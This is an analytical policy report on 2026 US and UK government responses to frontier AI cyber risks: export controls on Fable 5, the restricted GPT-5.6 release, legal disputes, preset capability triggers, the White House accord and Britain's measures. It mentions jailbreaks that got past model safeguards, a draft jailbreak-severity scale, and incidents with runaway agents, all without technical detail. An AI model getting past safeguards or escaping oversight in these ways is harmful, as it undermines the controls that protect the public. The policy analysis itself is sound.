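The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to security commitments. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide engineers to help with the tests and computing power for government research, and to notify officials of serious jailbreaks. The export control order left the government better placed to test Anthropic's next models, whatever its effect on cyber defence.

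CAISI tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The public has only the company's summary of their findings, but if it is accurate, the government's own testers did not share the view that the old safeguards were inadequate.

### GPT-5.6 and the pattern in the evidence

The administration intervened earlier with OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according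 to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 companies got access on 26 June with the government's approval. TechSpot found no clear criteria for choosing them. OpenAI executives said that day that the voluntary framework in the executive order did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Officials therefore approved partners more than five weeks before they finished the rules.

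Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISI then ran more tests and OpenAI met officials. The administration cleared the model on 7 July, and OpenAI released it two days later.

| Step | Main evidence reported | Did government testing supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| April: limited release of Mythos Preview | Anthropic's findings about its own model | No, Anthropic made the decision |
| 2 June: executive order | The hacking abilities of Mythos | Unclear, though UK AISI had published results in April |
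| 12 June: directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report and calls from at least five other companies | Apparently not |
| 26 June: Mythos 5 returns to some partners | Lutnick's judgement about safeguards | Possibly |
| 26 June: limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's preview of the model for officials | Not publicly known |
| 30 June: controls lifted | A new filter, CAISI's tests and Anthropic's commitments | In part |
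| 7 July: GPT-5.6 cleared | CAISI's tests and meetings with OpenAI | Yes |

As far as the public record shows, government testing helped officials lift restrictions more than it helped them decide when to impose them. An early-warning system should do both. UK AISI and CAISI were each working on Fable's safeguards around the time of its launch, so the government could have asked them how serious Amazon's finding was before acting. A day or two of checking would have been reasonable for a model that was already on sale, and officials could have asked Anthropic to suspend the product in the meantime.

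### Whether giving someone access is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule requires, and finds the legal basis at least plausible on its face. The main difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 never receive the model, but send it text over the internet and get text back.

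American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule would apply to Fable 5 only if using the model counted as a "release" of its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that a stretch, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that people can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it.

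Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks this power. The department also restricted foreigners from all countries by relying on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented.

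Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued in June to strike down the directive. Because Commerce has since lifted the controls, the court may never rule on whether the directive was lawful. The government therefore has a power it can use very quickly but that could fail the first time a developer seriously challenges it. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the law firm HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in its position may also get better results by negotiating. A developer that is less concerned about its relationship with the government, or that would be hurt more by a shutdown, might go to court instead.

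### The dispute over de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress has made the fullest argument that these steps amount to licensing. It points out that officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, under an unpublished framework. It cites the June export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, later made a similar case in an essay for Lawfare, so the two pieces represent one view.

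Conner worries most about abuse. A president could secretly give an early model to one political party and not the other, or hold back a company's model while a rival's goes on sale. He has no evidence that this has happened, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He proposes giving the executive temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

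Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments may need to stop truly dangerous models, but calls this directive arbitrary because it came after release and had no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic protested against the directive but similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. An established developer may be able to afford such a process more easily than a small competitor, so Anthropic's support doesn't prove that the process would be fair to everyone.

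Other critics object to the restriction itself. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Herrera and Nolan also question whether the letter could survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion makes a related argument in its lawsuit. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said that holding back American models would only leave the country behind, because criminals ignore export rules. He would rather the government focused on securing networks. His argument is strongest for abilities that other models already have. If Fable 5 gave attackers a new ability, a few weeks of delay could have helped defenders even if criminals ignored the rules.

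Officials describe their actions as ordinary caution. One told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration until the government's own systems were secure enough. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, blamed Anthropic for dismissing the jailbreak instead of fixing it or pausing access. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the problem serious but easy to resolve.

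Some people suspected a grudge, since the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that a grudge wasn't the whole explanation. However, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch, and nobody has published a standard that would explain the difference.

The June order made later requests hard to refuse, so the licensing argument fits the events better than the official description of a voluntary system. The government may still have been right to step in. A law like the one Conner proposes could let it act almost as quickly. For example, an order that expired after 30 days unless a court extended it would have covered all 18 days of the Fable shutdown, and officials would have had to explain why they needed any longer.

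### Triggers set in advance

A preset trigger, like the if-then commitments that Winter and Bullock recommend, ties an action to a threshold before any model reaches it. A government might decide to warn hospitals as soon as a model can take over a certain simulated network, and to restrict access to the model if its safeguards also fail. Officials can act sooner because they have already decided what to do, and developers know what to expect. A preset trigger also makes it harder for a government to treat two companies differently, or for a company to lobby for an exemption.

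The official "Mythos level" bar worked a little like a trigger, but without a published measure, outsiders could not tell which models were above it. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use a temporary export category, 0Y521, to publish the technical threshold that concerns it.

The nearest thing to a worked-out scale comes from the companies. Anthropic is drafting a way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores four things:

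- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's technique would score very low for capability gain if weaker models can do the same. UK AISI's would probably score higher, but experts needed days to develop it, which would lower its score for ease of use. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks. The draft doesn't specify when a government should act, and the companies that would do the scoring have a financial interest in low scores. Officials could have their own testers answer the same four questions.

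Uncertain measurements are the main weakness of any trigger. Suppose a government restricts any model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts on a test network. With ten attempts, a model whose true success rate is 40% has a 37% chance of setting off the trigger by luck, and one with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of not setting it off. With 100 attempts, these chances fall to about 3% and 2%.

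Officials could warn defenders when the top of the uncertainty range passes the threshold, and restrict a model only when the bottom does. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a range from 31% to 83%. With a threshold of 50%, that would justify a warning but no restriction. A model that succeeded in 11 of 11 attempts, with a range from 74% to 100%, would justify both. This approach limits the harm from a false alarm, but evaluators would have to run enough tests to make a restriction possible.

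More testing doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A test on a network without defenders may set off a trigger too early, and one with a small computing budget may set it off months late. Thresholds also go out of date as open-weight models improve, because restricting a closed model achieves little once anyone can download an equivalent. A good trigger would therefore need a review date and a rule for ending the restriction. In June an official said Fable 5 should stay locked until the government's systems were hardened, which gave Anthropic no way to know when the restriction would end.

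### The White House Accord

The main American agreement of the autumn relies on companies to control themselves. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditing. On 3 December they met officials and set dates for the first steps, CNA reports.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By the same date, they are to announce a process for internal controls, partly to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

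The auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. That isn't a serious problem if they spend January learning how the companies operate, but the first useful audits will probably come later in 2027. The published milestones also contain no threshold at which a company must delay a model or tell the government what its auditor found. They address the year's incidents with runaway agents more than the warnings about what attackers could do with a model.

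At the same meeting, the two sides repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A government can also respond to a warning with reassurance, which can save defenders needless work. But network operators would have more reason to rely on that reassurance if the government published its analysis.

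### Britain's response

The British government responded to the cyber warning with money and a bill, and to the warning about self-improving AI mainly with diplomacy. According to 10 Downing Street, the Budget added £500 million to the £200 million that the previous Spending Review had provided. The new money will pay for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for councils, hospitals and schools. Burnham also ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences and promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December.

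The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set tougher rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and would cover data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill doesn't yet clearly cover government services, although the attack that most alarmed ministers was on the Department for Work and Pensions. The government has promised an amendment, but it would only commit the government to reviewing whether to include such services.

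None of this gives UK AISI the right to test models or a minister the power to delay one. Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. On 28 November he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research, and he planned to call the head of OpenAI.

Burnham's larger aim is an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. It would commit countries to keep AI under human control, be open about risks and incidents, subject developers to independent checks, and use AI for public benefit. UK AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham hopes leaders will agree the compact at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

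That is almost a year after UK AISI's letter. If the length of hacking tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow nearly sixfold in that time. The Straits Times reports that Burnham acknowledged the world couldn't wait that long to act. Still, most of the British measures that could take effect sooner protect likely targets, and would do little if AI development itself became hard to control. Before the summit, Britain could seek a narrower agreement, for example on who must tell whom when a developer sees signs that its models are improving themselves without human help.

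On 4 December King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to present ten principles for responsible AI, which grew out of a September meeting at Dumfries House, his residence in Scotland. Burnham attended, and Adevărul's *Regele Charles a reunit șefii OpenAI, Google și Nvidia* lists representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the guests. The principles include caution in developing the most advanced systems and human responsibility for the most serious decisions.

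The Ditchley Foundation, which helped run the discussions, said the ten principles were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). They don't define a dangerous capability or commit anyone to a response when a model has one, so companies still decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued at the September meeting that it was up to individual companies to test their products and hold back any that weren't safe enough, according to The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026).
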